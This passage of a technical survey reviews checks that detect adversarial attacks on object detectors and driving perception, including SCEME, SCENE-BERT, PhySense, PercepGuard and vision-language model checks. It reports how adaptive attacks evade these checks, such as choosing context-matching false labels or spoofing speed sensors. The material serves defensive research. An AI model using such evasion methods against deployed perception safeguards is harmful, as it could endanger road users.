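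One of SCEME's mistakes is perhaps the clearest sign that it uses an object's surroundings. After an attack made the detector misclassify a horse, SCEME also flagged an unaltered person in the same image, because the false label had changed the person's context profile. Li and colleagues report that such errors were rare.

### Attackers who know about SCEME

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, tested SCEME against adaptive attacks. Four of the six researchers had also worked on SCEME. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 10 steps, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale. In the white-box test, the attacker also had complete knowledge of the detector and the auto-encoders. The attacker tried to cause a wrong detection while keeping the reconstruction error low. For miscategorisation and appearing attacks, Yin and colleagues picked the false class at random, which makes the attack harder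 than if the attacker could choose a class that suits the scene.

The fooling rate is the share of attacks that fool the object detector, and the bypass rate is the share of those that SCEME then fails to flag. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attacks that both fool the detector and get past SCEME. At the threshold used, SCEME wrongly flags 10% of clean images.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary: fooling rate | Ordinary: bypass rate | Ordinary: overall success | Adaptive: fooling rate | Adaptive: bypass rate | Adaptive: overall success |
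| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, miscategorisation | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% |
| VOC, hiding | 98.6% | 30.1% | 30% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86% |
| VOC, appearing | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39% | 68.2% | 96.4% | 66% |
| COCO, miscategorisation | 93.1% | 11.9% | 11% | 86.9% | 83.7% | 73% |
| COCO, hiding | 97.3% | 11.2% | 11% | 90.8% | 75.5% | 69% |
| COCO, appearing | 78.1% | 19.4% | 15% | 66.4% | 86.1% | 57% |

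SCEME is useful against ordinary attacks. For miscategorisation on VOC, it reduces the attacker's success rate from 97% to 19%. An adaptive attacker succeeds 80% of the time, and most of the failures occur because the attack doesn't fool the object detector in the first place.

This threshold is set so that 90% of clean images pass the check. Adaptive miscategorisation attacks on VOC pass 90.5% of the time, so an alarm is almost no evidence of such an attack. Appearing attacks pass 96.4% of the time, so SCEME flags them less often than it flags clean images. SCEME is still somewhat useful on COCO, where it flags 24.5% of the successful hiding attacks.

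In two examples from Yin and colleagues, the adaptive attack also created objects that suited the false label. When it made the detector label a car as a television monitor, part of the car park became a table. When it turned another car into a bicycle, a person appeared on top of it. Yin and colleagues had not specified these extra objects, which emerged because they helped lower the reconstruction error.

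### Less knowledge, less access and fuller scenes

The attacker does not need the defender's actual models. In the gray-box test, Yin and colleagues trained a substitute detector and substitute auto-encoders on different photographs from the same collection, computed the perturbations using these substitutes, and tried them on the defended system. For miscategorisation on VOC, the fooling rate was 88.1% and the bypass rate 92.3%, giving an overall success rate of about 81%, no worse than with full knowledge. On COCO, success fell from 73% with full knowledge to 64%, mainly because the attack fooled the detector less often. In both cases the attacker knew the design of the check and had similar data, so the results don't cover an attacker who has to guess what kind of check is in use.

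Restricting the perturbation to the target object made more difference. On VOC, the fooling rate for miscategorisation fell from 88.6% to 66.7%, while the bypass rate stayed at 88.7%, so overall success dropped from 80% to 59%. Overall success dropped from 66% to 33% for appearing attacks and from 86% to 79% for hiding attacks. Yin and colleagues suggest that hiding attacks are less affected because a missing object seldom violates the context. They don't give fooling rates for ordinary attacks restricted to the object, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the check and how much to the smaller perturbed area.

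This restricted attacker changes only one object, as Li and colleagues assume, yet most of the attacks that fool the detector still get past SCEME. The surrounding pixels stay the same, but the detector's features for them may change, because each region's features depend partly on the rest of the image. A digital perturbation inside one box could therefore affect the profiles of neighbouring regions. Assuming that the attacker cannot change the context is safer when a check gets its context from a separate source than when it uses the attacked model's own features.

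On COCO, overall attack success tended to fall as the number of objects in a scene rose, probably because the attacker has to keep more relationships consistent at once. This seems to be an advantage of using object–object context, but it offers the least protection in simple scenes, such as a single sign beside an empty road.

All these perturbations were digital. A physical sticker must work from many distances and angles, and keeping the reconstruction error low across all of them would be harder for an attacker. Yin and colleagues did not test this.

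### Two measures that cannot be compared

Li and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.938 and Yin and colleagues report a bypass rate of 19.9%, both for ordinary digital miscategorisation attacks on VOC. The ROC-AUC is calculated over individual regions and all thresholds, whereas the bypass rate is calculated over whole images at a single threshold and includes only attacks that fooled the detector.

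Yin and colleagues flag an image if even one of its regions exceeds the threshold, so a false positive rate of 10% for images can require a very strict threshold for regions. If an image has 20 clean regions with independent errors, a threshold that flags 0.5% of clean regions flags about 10% of clean images, since 1 − 0.995²⁰ is roughly 0.1. With 100 regions per image, the threshold could flag only about 0.1% of clean regions to keep the same rate for images. The rule also provides several chances to detect an attack, because any of the boxes over the target can exceed the threshold, as can the box of a bystander like the person near the horse.

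As a result, the two measures can rank attacks differently. On VOC, digital hiding attacks have a higher ROC-AUC than miscategorisation attacks (0.981 against 0.938), which suggests that they are easier to detect. Yet ordinary hiding attacks bypass the check more often (30.1% against 19.9%). The attacks also differed, since Li and colleagues perturbed only the object's box, while Yin and colleagues perturbed the whole image. The safest comparison is between the ordinary and adaptive attacks within *ADC*, where the models, images and threshold are the same.

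### Later work and newer object detectors

Yin and colleagues concluded that modelling context robustly remained an open problem. No repaired version of SCEME seems to have appeared since, and attacks have continued to develop. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) describes an attack by Cai and colleagues whose results fit the scene's context even when the attacker cannot look inside the detector.

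SCEME also depends on a two-stage detector. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes together, so a version of SCEME for them would need another source of regions to compare. Li and colleagues expected their general idea to apply more broadly, but they tested it only on Faster R-CNN.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 object detectors, using 94,000 images. They found that natural-looking patches are difficult to defend against because of their data distribution, rather than the fine-grained patterns that researchers had commonly blamed. If such patches resemble ordinary image content, checks for unusual features would detect less, and the fit between an object and its surroundings would matter more. They also found that how well the detector still recognises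 the attacked object is a better guide to a defence's performance than the defence's accuracy in detecting patches.

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses object–object context more explicitly. It protects YOLOv3, an older one-stage detector, in driving scenes. It estimates each object's position in three dimensions and infers the object's class from its size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with other road users. Interactions help because other road users respond to the real object even when the detector misclassifies it. If a patch makes the detector classify a car as a pedestrian, the driver behind it still keeps a distance suited to a car.

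PhySense treats two objects as interacting if the areas in which they risk a collision overlap, or if their predicted paths cross and both should reach the crossing point soon and at nearly the same time. Rules then classify the interaction as one of 25 types, such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist. A conditional random field combines the interaction type with the other evidence to choose labels for all linked objects together. PhySense flags an object if its inferred label differs from the detector's.

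On nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, PhySense flagged 99.7% of objects that large patches had caused the detector to misclassify, and wrongly flagged 5.1% of correctly classified ones. It recovered the right label in about 98% of cases, compared with 88.6% without the interactions between objects and 70.2% without the object's size. Evidence about the object itself again helped more than evidence from its neighbours, although losing the neighbours still raised the share of wrong labels from about 2% to 11%. The test used only five broad classes, all road users, so it doesn't show whether the method could tell one kind of road sign from another. Yu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, and say that PhySense makes attacks harder but not impossible.

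In the closest recent test on newer detectors, including some built on transformers, Chen and colleagues compared the outputs of an object detector and an instance segmentation model. They attacked one model at a time and also tried to fool both in the same way. The two models' outputs had an average agreement of 0.91 on clean images. An attack on the detector alone reduced this to 0.10, an uncoordinated attack on both models to 0.34, and an attack on both that also rewarded similar outputs to 0.52. Checking for agreement still detected this last attack with a ROC-AUC of 0.95.

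This result is better than SCEME's against adaptive attacks, but the attack had two limitations. It rewarded similarity between the models' raw proposals, while the check counts matching boxes and labels in the final output. An attack that optimized for those matches more directly might succeed more often. The attack also ruined nearly all the detections in the image, reducing the detector's accuracy score from 29.8 to 1.2, whereas an attacker who wants to hide one pedestrian needs to change much less.

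Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attack makes the detector miss one of them. All nine remaining detections match, as do nine of the ten objects from the segmentation model, so the shares are 1 and 0.9. Their harmonic mean is 0.95, which is higher than the average agreement on clean images. If the scene contains only two objects, hiding one from the detector reduces the agreement to 0.67, which gives the check a much better chance of detecting the attack. Chen and colleagues report that their check caught a printed patch that stopped the detector from recognising traffic signs. On a crowded street, its effectiveness would depend on how many other objects the two models agree on.

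## Checking the list of detected objects with a language model

SCEME takes its context from inside Faster R-CNN, so it can't protect an object detector of a different design. But every object detector outputs a list of classes and boxes, and sometimes the list alone reveals an attack, as when it contains a bus and a toothbrush. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a check called SCENE-BERT that needs only this list. The check turns the list into a sentence, masks one word at a time, and uses a language model to estimate how well the masked word fits the others.

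### Turning a scene into a sentence

Each detected object becomes one word, which combines its class with its rough position. The check divides the image into a three-by-three grid, and the object's position is the cell that contains the centre of its box. The word doesn't encode the box's size or shape, so a distant car and a car that fills half the picture can produce the same word. The check then puts the words in order of cell number to form a sentence.

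The 20 classes of PASCAL VOC give 20 × 9 = 180 possible words, and the 80 classes of COCO give 720. The language model receives each word only as a unique number, so it can't use information about buses or toothbrushes from ordinary English text. It also has to learn about a cat in the middle of the picture separately from a cat in the corner.

The model is a small version of the language model RoBERTa. Yin and colleagues trained it on the correct labels that come with the photographs in each dataset. They masked random words in each sentence and adjusted the model to predict them from the words before and after. This training requires neither attacked images nor an object detector.

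To check a new image, SCENE-BERT masks each word in turn and records the probability that the model gives to the word the detector reported. The score for the image is the lowest of these probabilities:

s = minᵢ p(wᵢ | all the other words)

The check flags the image if *s* falls below a threshold. Because it uses the minimum, many correct labels can't compensate for one implausible label. However, a real object in an unusual place can also lower the score.

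### An example with four objects

Suppose a photograph of a living room shows a cat, a television monitor, a sofa and a chair. If the cells are numbered from 0 to 8, starting at the top left, the sentence might be "3 cat, 5 monitor, 6 sofa, 7 chair". Now suppose an attacker makes the detector label the cat a boat. The table shows invented probabilities for the clean image, for this attack, and for a different attack that hides the cat.

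| Masked word | Clean image | Cat labelled as boat | Cat hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 3: cat or boat | 0.10 | 0.001 | – |
| Cell 5: monitor | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Cell 6: sofa | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Cell 7: chair | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.27 |

Even correct words get modest probabilities, because the model divides probability among many classes and positions. With a threshold of 0.02, the check flags the boat and passes the clean image. The false label also makes the other three objects less likely, but the check uses only the lowest probability.

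Hiding the cat raises the score, because the cat was the least predictable object in the room. If the attacker had instead made the detector label the cat as a dog, the language model might have given "dog" a probability of 0.09, and the image would have passed the check.

### Results on PASCAL VOC and COCO

Yin and colleagues tested the check on Faster R-CNN and YOLO. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 10 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the ROC-AUC for whole images. For SCEME, an image's score is the highest reconstruction error among its regions.

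| Dataset and object detector | Check | Miscategorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| VOC, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| VOC, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
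| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| COCO, YOLO | SCENE-BERT | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| COCO, YOLO | Feature squeezing | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

They describe SCENE-BERT as comparable to SCEME and only 5% worse. This is fair for miscategorisation and appearing attacks, but not for hiding attacks, where SCENE-BERT scores 0.74 and SCEME scores 0.95. They give no SCEME results for COCO.

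The check did little better than chance at detecting hiding attacks on COCO. COCO images contain more objects than VOC images, and removing one usually leaves a list that still makes sense. SCENE-BERT can detect a missing object only when the remaining objects are unlikely without it, such as a row of chairs with no table. SCEME can still examine the region where the object was.

Using the objects' positions improves attack detection, even though the grid is coarse. When the score used only the class, the ROC-AUC on VOC with Faster R-CNN fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for miscategorisation attacks, from 0.74 to 0.63 for hiding attacks and from 0.88 to 0.84 for appearing attacks.

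These results are also better evidence than SCEME's that object–object context helps detect attacks, because SCENE-BERT doesn't use the object's appearance and still reaches about 0.85 on COCO for miscategorisation and appearing attacks. In two examples, it detected attacks that SCEME missed, one that relabelled a bird as a boat and one that relabelled a horse as a dining table. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders relied more on visual features than on context.

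### What the check gains and loses by using only the list

SCENE-BERT works with any object detector that uses the same classes, without being retrained. It should also be fast, since it runs a small model once for each detected object, whereas SCEME processes hundreds of proposed regions. The method of attack matters little, because a sticker and a digital perturbation that cause the same false detection produce the same sentence.

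Another advantage over SCEME is that an attacker who perturbs one object has less influence over the evidence. The perturbation affects SCENE-BERT only if it changes the detected classes or moves a box into another cell.

The disadvantage is that the list contains little information. If the detector finds only one object, masking its name leaves no other words in the sentence, so the probability can reflect only how common that name is. Yin and colleagues left single-object images out of their experiments, so the results don't cover a lone sign beside an empty road. The list also omits anything the detector has no class for. Neither VOC nor COCO has a class for pedestrian crossings, so SCENE-BERT couldn't use a crossing as evidence against a speed limit sign, while SCEME could use it as a background region.

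False labels that suit the scene are the most serious problem. For example, SCENE-BERT misses a bus labelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that such attacks are less harmful, since an autonomous vehicle would avoid hitting either. That is reasonable for a bus and a car, but confusing two road signs can be dangerous even when both are plausible. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a suitable label, without altering the context. With 80 classes, an attacker who has a similar language model could try every label for an object and keep those that pass. In the tests, attackers were assumed to know everything about the object detector, but none of the attacks were designed to evade the check.

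### When all the false labels suit one another

An attacker who wants a particular implausible label can also change the labels of the surrounding objects to match. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022) tested this on 500 VOC images with two to six objects each. The defender used a simple rule that accepts a list of detected objects if every pair of classes in it has appeared together in a training image. An attack succeeded only if the target object received the intended false label and the list passed. The attacker had one attempt and no feedback.

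The attacker chose the other labels either at random or to suit the false label, and the table compares the two kinds of attack. The attacker computed the perturbation on Faster R-CNN, then tried it on that detector and three others.

| Perturbation limit | Faster R-CNN, random labels | Faster R-CNN, matching labels | Other detectors, random labels | Other detectors, matching labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
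| 10 | 30% | 71% | 14–18% | 23–28% |
| 20 | 35% | 88% | 24–31% | 44–53% |
| 50 | 34% | 93% | 25–30% | 51–62% |

With random labels, raising the limit from 10 to 50 hardly helps the attacker on Faster R-CNN. A limit of 10 already allows enough perturbation, and most of the remaining failures are probably due to the rule. With matching labels, the rule stops few attacks.

SCENE-BERT should be harder to evade than this rule, which ignores position and accepts a pair of classes even if it has occurred only once. Cai and colleagues didn't test their attack on SCENE-BERT or SCEME. They also assumed that the attacker and the defender had the same information about which classes go together, and acknowledged that this would rarely be true in practice.

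The assumption may not matter much for everyday photographs. An earlier paper, *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021), compared how often classes occur together in VOC and COCO and found an average correlation of 0.90. This suggests that a defender would gain little by keeping the training photographs secret, at least for common objects.

The same paper found that matching labels help to fool the object detector even without a check. Across its tests, the success rate rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. On VOC with a perturbation limit of 20, the average success rate against six detectors that the attacker had not used was 29% when the attack targeted one object, 40% when it also gave other objects random labels, and 46% when those labels fitted the target. Much of the gain therefore came from attacking more objects, regardless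 of their labels.

All these attacks perturbed the whole image digitally. An attacker who can only put a sticker on one sign would find it much harder to change how the detector labels everything around it.

### Person re-identification

In person re-identification, a system takes a picture of someone from one camera and searches a gallery for pictures of the same person from other cameras. The system has no fixed list of classes, because the people it has to find are not in its training data. An attacker perturbs the query picture so that the search returns the wrong people.

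*Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the query's 15 best matches as context. Normally these pictures resemble both the query and each other, and other re-identification models retrieve many of the same ones. After an attack, the matches often show different people. The check measures all three kinds of agreement. With four models, this gives 4 × (15 + 105 + 15) = 540 numbers, since 15 pictures form 105 pairs. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked queries, uses these numbers to classify the query as clean or attacked.

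On Market1501, a standard collection of pedestrian pictures, the check reached a ROC-AUC of 0.998 and an accuracy of 98.5% against an attack designed to disrupt the ranking of the matches. The best competing method, which uses no context and looks for disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels, scored 0.982 and 94.3%.

Each kind of agreement was useful on its own. Agreement between models gave an accuracy of 94.9%, similarity to the query 93.6%, and similarity among the matches 90.9%. Networks trained on one of four general-purpose attacks detected the other three with at least 93.7% accuracy.

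Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker tried to make the search results more consistent. This lowered the check's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points when the attacker knew only the model under attack, and by 3.5 points when the attacker knew all the models. In the second, the attacker tried to make every model retrieve the same wrong person. This worked for only 211 of 3,368 queries, and the check caught 88.6% of those, so about 24 attacks (0.7% of all queries) fooled every model and escaped the check.

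These results against adaptive attacks are much better than SCEME's. One reason may be that the context comes from a gallery the attacker cannot alter, although the perturbed query still determines which pictures the search returns. If every match shows the same wrong person, the matches agree with each other, and the check has to rely more on the other two signals. The low success rate could also mean that the attack was poorly optimised, as in the original tests of the temporal check for speech. No outside team appears to have tried a stronger attack.

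### Asking a general-purpose model

SCENE-BERT learns only from labelled photographs. A large language model has learned from ordinary text, so it might recognise an odd combination of objects that is absent from those photographs. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) applied this idea to driving and robotics. A language model reasoned step by step about the objects in a scene and flagged combinations that could confuse the system. Its judgements generally agreed with human reasoning. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several newer models on real driving scenes that were hard to interpret. Both papers aimed to detect unusual scenes, not attacks.

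A false label can make such a system fail. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had to use correct descriptions in its tests on simulated driving scenes, because the object detector's mistakes made its descriptions unreliable. A check for attacks should flag some of these mistakes, but it would need another way to tell attacks from ordinary errors. The tests also needed a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model did worse as the number of objects grew.

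Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can examine the scene directly. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) prompts one to detect whether an image contains an adversarial patch. The system divides the image into a grid and searches a database for known patches that look similar. It then gives the model these patches, and images containing them, as examples. This method is closer to recognising known attacks than to judging whether a label is plausible.

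On APRICOT, a collection of 873 photographs of printed patches, giving Google's Gemini 2.0 four examples raised its accuracy from 56–63%, depending on the size of the patch, to 94–98%. Without examples, it did slightly worse than a simple search for similar patches, which scored 57–70%. Asking a model of that generation whether an image looked attacked, without giving it examples, was therefore not a good check.

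APRICOT is of little use for measuring false alarms, because every photograph in it contains a patch. On a second set of 400 images, half of them clean, accuracy with Gemini and four examples was between 91% and 99%. Kazoom and colleagues list faster processing as future work, particularly for real-time use. The two attacks they tested target image classifiers, not the vision-language model that does the checking.

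Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, study how to detect attacks on the vision-language model itself. They measure how strongly an image matches many general descriptions, how these matches relate, and how much they change when the image is slightly altered. A small classifier then detects unusual patterns in these measurements. They report that the method detects the kinds of attack used in training well and other kinds somewhat less well. They also examined adaptive attacks and the amount of computation required, and conclude that the method is a useful complement to other checks.

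A vision-language model can also improve recognition instead of checking it. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) does this for road signs, lane keeping and vehicle detection. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) transfers knowledge from such a model to smaller sign classifiers. With paper strips on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, the improved classifiers were right in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 for the ordinary ones. The test was small, with four classifiers at four distances, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. A defender could also compare the two models' answers and flag any disagreement, which would give a check like Chen and colleagues' for driving scenes.

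### Whether the checking model can be fooled too

A vision-language model that takes the image as input also receives the attacker's perturbation. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (2026) cites perturbations that work across several such models and prompts. It also describes how models that match images with text can classify an object by the words written on it. A sticker could therefore carry both a pattern that fools the object detector and text that misleads the check.

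Malik's results suggest the same thing. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes the robustness of vision-language driving systems to physical attacks as unclear.

SCENE-BERT avoids direct attacks of this kind because it receives only classes and positions. But this also means it can't check a plausible label against the image. A vision-language model can, but it receives the same pixels as the object detector, so an attacker could target it directly. Using both models for the check would make sense if it were hard to fool them together, but none of these tests measured that.

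### Noticing frames out of order

A vision-language model could in principle also check video, by judging whether one frame plausibly follows another. Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026), in *What's the Catch?*, tested a basic requirement for this with the TimeCatch benchmark. They swapped two neighbouring frames in sequences of four to eight images and asked five openly available models whether anything was out of order. For comparison, they replaced one frame with random noise.

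The models often recognised the noise, with a best accuracy of 99.6%. For swapped frames, the best result was 57.4%, on videos of competitive diving, where guessing would give 50%. On driving scenes, the best was 53.9%. On a smaller sample, people detected 75.0% to 91.7% of swaps correctly, while no model exceeded 70% on any dataset.

The frames were mostly a second or more apart, and Hradil and Sánchez Villegas removed neighbouring frames that were nearly identical, so the changes were usually visible. Different prompts and longer sequences didn't help consistently. In a separate test of models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones did better but still had difficulty. The benchmark didn't include the leading commercial models, which may perform better.

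Swapped frames are not adversarial examples, and noise is much easier to spot than most perturbations. Still, a model that can't tell whether a car is moving forwards or backwards is unlikely to notice that an object's motion doesn't match its label. For the models tested, comparing frames directly, as AdvIT does, seems a better basis for a video check.

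## Driving: checking an object's class against its motion

The vision-language models in the TimeCatch tests could barely tell whether two driving frames were in the right order. A self-driving car does not need that skill, because its software already tracks every detected object from frame to frame. A check can compare each object's recorded movement with its reported class.

### How a vehicle follows objects

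The object detector processes each frame separately. A tracker then links the boxes that belong to the same object into a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design, in which each track has a Kalman filter that estimates the object's position and velocity. For each new frame, the filter predicts where the object should be, and the tracker matches these predictions to the detected boxes by how much they overlap (IoU). The filter then corrects its estimate using the matched box.

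Two settings make the tracker tolerant of the detector's mistakes. A new track starts only after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, the hit count. A track without a matching box survives for R frames, the reserved age. A common recommendation is 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

An attacker who simply hides an object must therefore fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. If the attack has an independent 98% chance of success on each frame, the chance that it succeeds on all 60 is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

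### PercepGuard: predicting the class from the track

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, present a check called PercepGuard, which predicts each object's class a second time, using only its track. A box *b* consists of four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. An LSTM, a recurrent neural network, reads the boxes one by one and updates a summary *g* of everything so far:

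gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁)

A final layer turns *g* into a probability for each class. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the most probable class differs from the one the detector reports. It never processes the pixels, so keeping a patch in every frame does not help an attacker evade it, though doing so may help against AdvIT.

Suppose a car drives at 36 km/h towards a pedestrian standing on the pavement, 3 metres to the right of the camera's path. A pattern on the pedestrian's jacket makes the detector report "car". Over five frames taken 0.2 seconds apart, the distance shrinks from 20 to 12 metres. The pedestrian's box might grow from 8.5% to 14% of the image height while its centre drifts from 58% to 64% of the image width. The box stays nearly three times as tall as it is wide. The LSTM might give "person" a probability of 0.9 and "car" 0.04, so PercepGuard raises an alarm.

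The box around a parked car in the same place would drift and grow in the same way, so in this example the box's shape is the main evidence that the object is a pedestrian rather than a car. Motion would help more if the pedestrian were walking across the road.

Man and colleagues found that about five frames were enough. They convert this to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but both of their datasets have only five frames per second, so five frames cover most of a second. Objects move much less across the image in 0.17 seconds, and the tests don't show that a track that short would be enough.

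### Why the vehicle's own speed helps

The boxes show movement only relative to the camera. Suppose two cars drive at 30 mph, one behind the other. In the rear car's video, the box around the front car stays in place and keeps its size, just like the box around a person standing in front of a stopped car. An attacker who wants the front car to pass for a person only has to make its box narrow.

This is harder if the LSTM also receives the rear car's speed. An object that stays the same distance ahead of a car going 30 mph must also be going 30 mph. Man and colleagues therefore add two velocities to each box: the vehicle's own and the object's relative to the vehicle. Each velocity has three components, so the LSTM receives ten numbers per frame instead of four.

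### What the adaptive attacker could change

In the main tests, the attacker wanted the detector to label a car as a person. The adaptive attacker knew all the parameters of the detector and of PercepGuard and had the raw video. The attack looked for a sequence of perturbations Δ, one for each frame, that minimises

‖Δ‖ + 100 · L_MC + 100 · L_ST

L_MC measures how far the detector is from reporting "person" in every frame, and L_ST measures the same for the LSTM. The first term of the objective keeps the perturbation small, but the perturbation's size has no fixed limit, so the theorem linking detection to robust classification does not apply.

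The attacker could change only the pixels inside a square patch on the car, and could not alter the vehicle's internal network or, except where noted in the table, its other sensors. Frames were 416 by 416 pixels, and the largest patch, 60 by 60, could cover the whole back of most cars. BDD100K consists of real driving videos, and CARLA is a driving simulator.

| Data | Patch | Attacker controls | Recall | Share of attacks that fool both |
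| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDD100K, boxes only | 20 × 20 | Camera image | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | 40 × 40 | Camera image | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | 60 × 60 | Camera image | 85.7% | 12.6% |
| CARLA, with speeds | 60 × 60 | Camera image | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| CARLA, with speeds | 60 × 60 | Camera image and LiDAR | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| CARLA, with speeds | 60 × 60 | Camera image and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
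| CARLA, with speeds | 60 × 60 | All three | 72.7% | 24.8% |

Against attackers who didn't know about the check, recall on BDD100K was at least 99.6%.

The headline figures, 99% recall against adaptive attacks and a 5% false positive rate, come from different experiments. On CARLA, recall was 99% and the false positive rate was about 8%. On BDD100K, where the LSTM had no speed data, the false positive rate was 5% and adaptive attacks reduced recall to 86%.

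The change of dataset also makes it harder to tell how much the speed data helped, because CARLA has three broad classes instead of five, and Man and colleagues give no adaptive result for CARLA without speeds. The last four rows are better evidence, since they share the same data. An attacker who controls the speed sensor reduces recall to 85%, while controlling the LiDAR, the laser scanner that supplies the relative velocity, makes little difference. The growth of the box already shows how quickly the distance to the object is shrinking. Man and colleagues say that attacking the speed sensor requires equipment within centimetres of the vehicle.

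The patch's position also restricts the attacker. A patch inside a box can change the box's shape fairly easily, but moving the box away from the car is hard. When Man and colleagues edited the boxes directly, the LSTM's output changed for more than 87% of 181 tracks only once the edited boxes had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the originals. They then simulated a powerful projector that could alter everything except the sky, and recall fell to 42% on BDD100K, compared with 97% on CARLA with speeds. The paper reports that 62.7% of attacks on BDD100K fooled both systems, but its formula gives 51%.

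### Road tests and retests

For the road tests, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and put a projector on the dashboard of the car behind. They displayed pictures of people and stop signs as well as optimised patches, some adaptive. PercepGuard used speeds from the dashcam's GPS and detected 43 of 45 attacks (96%). In both misses, the screen showed a person while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal walking speed.

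People drove both vehicles through a parking garage and along campus streets at night, and the researchers analysed the videos afterwards. The monitor was only large enough to show the 20-by-20-pixel patch, which PercepGuard nearly always detected in simulation, even without speed data. Man and colleagues estimate that the 60-by-60 patch would need a 120-inch outdoor display, which costs about $40,000. The road tests are therefore evidence that PercepGuard works against attackers with modest equipment, but not that it works against the attack that was most successful in simulation.

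Two other teams have tested PercepGuard against their own defences. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences from BDD100K, slightly below the 0.812 to 0.834 of the paper's own method. Yu and colleagues, who developed PhySense, measured a recall of 95.9% but a false positive rate of 23.3%. They noticed that physical attacks often fail in some frames, which leaves gaps in the track. The object then seems to jump, so PercepGuard can mistake a cyclist for a faster vehicle.

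Man and colleagues also tested the LSTM with features from SCEME, the check that compares objects with their scene. Given sequences of SCEME's node features, the vectors that describe each region, in place of boxes, the LSTM classified 97% of clean tracks correctly and caught 98% of 200 attacked ones. With SCEME's gates, which are supposed to carry the context, its accuracy stayed below 40%. Accuracy was also below 40% with the gates and node features together, which suggests that training failed rather than that the gates hold no information.

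### PhySense: combining motion with other evidence

PercepGuard raises an alarm when an object's label and its track disagree. The second label, which PercepGuard infers from the track, is a fairly unreliable correction. When Yu and colleagues retested PercepGuard, this label was right for 72.7% of attacked objects. PhySense is meant to supply the correct label by combining an object's motion with its size, texture and interactions.

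To judge size, it looks up how often training objects with a similar length, width or height belonged to each class. For texture, a small classifier examines eight regions of the object's surface. For behaviour, a bidirectional LSTM uses the object's track to estimate what the object is doing, such as turning left. Simple physical rules then exclude impossible answers.

The conditional random field scores every possible set of labels for the scene. If yₖ is the label proposed for object *k*, the score is, in slightly simplified notation,

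E = Σₖ [ Σ_f p(yₖ | f) + w₁(yₖ) Σ_b p_b(k) ] + Σ₍ₖ,ⱼ₎ w₂(yₖ, yⱼ)

The first term sums the probabilities of the label given each attribute *f* (size and texture). The second sums p_b(k), the probability that the object shows behaviour *b*, over the behaviours that belong to the label. The last sum covers pairs of interacting objects. PhySense learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from labelled scenes and chooses the labels with the highest total.

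Suppose a patch makes the detector label a car as a pedestrian while another car follows it. For the label "car", size might contribute 0.9, texture 0.6, behaviour 0.8 and interaction 0.5, a total of 2.8. For "pedestrian", the values might be 0.05, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 0.55. PhySense would flag the object and suggest "car". If the patch also fooled the texture classifier, so that it gave 0.1 for "car" and 0.9 for "pedestrian", the totals would be 2.3 and 1.15, and PhySense would still suggest "car".

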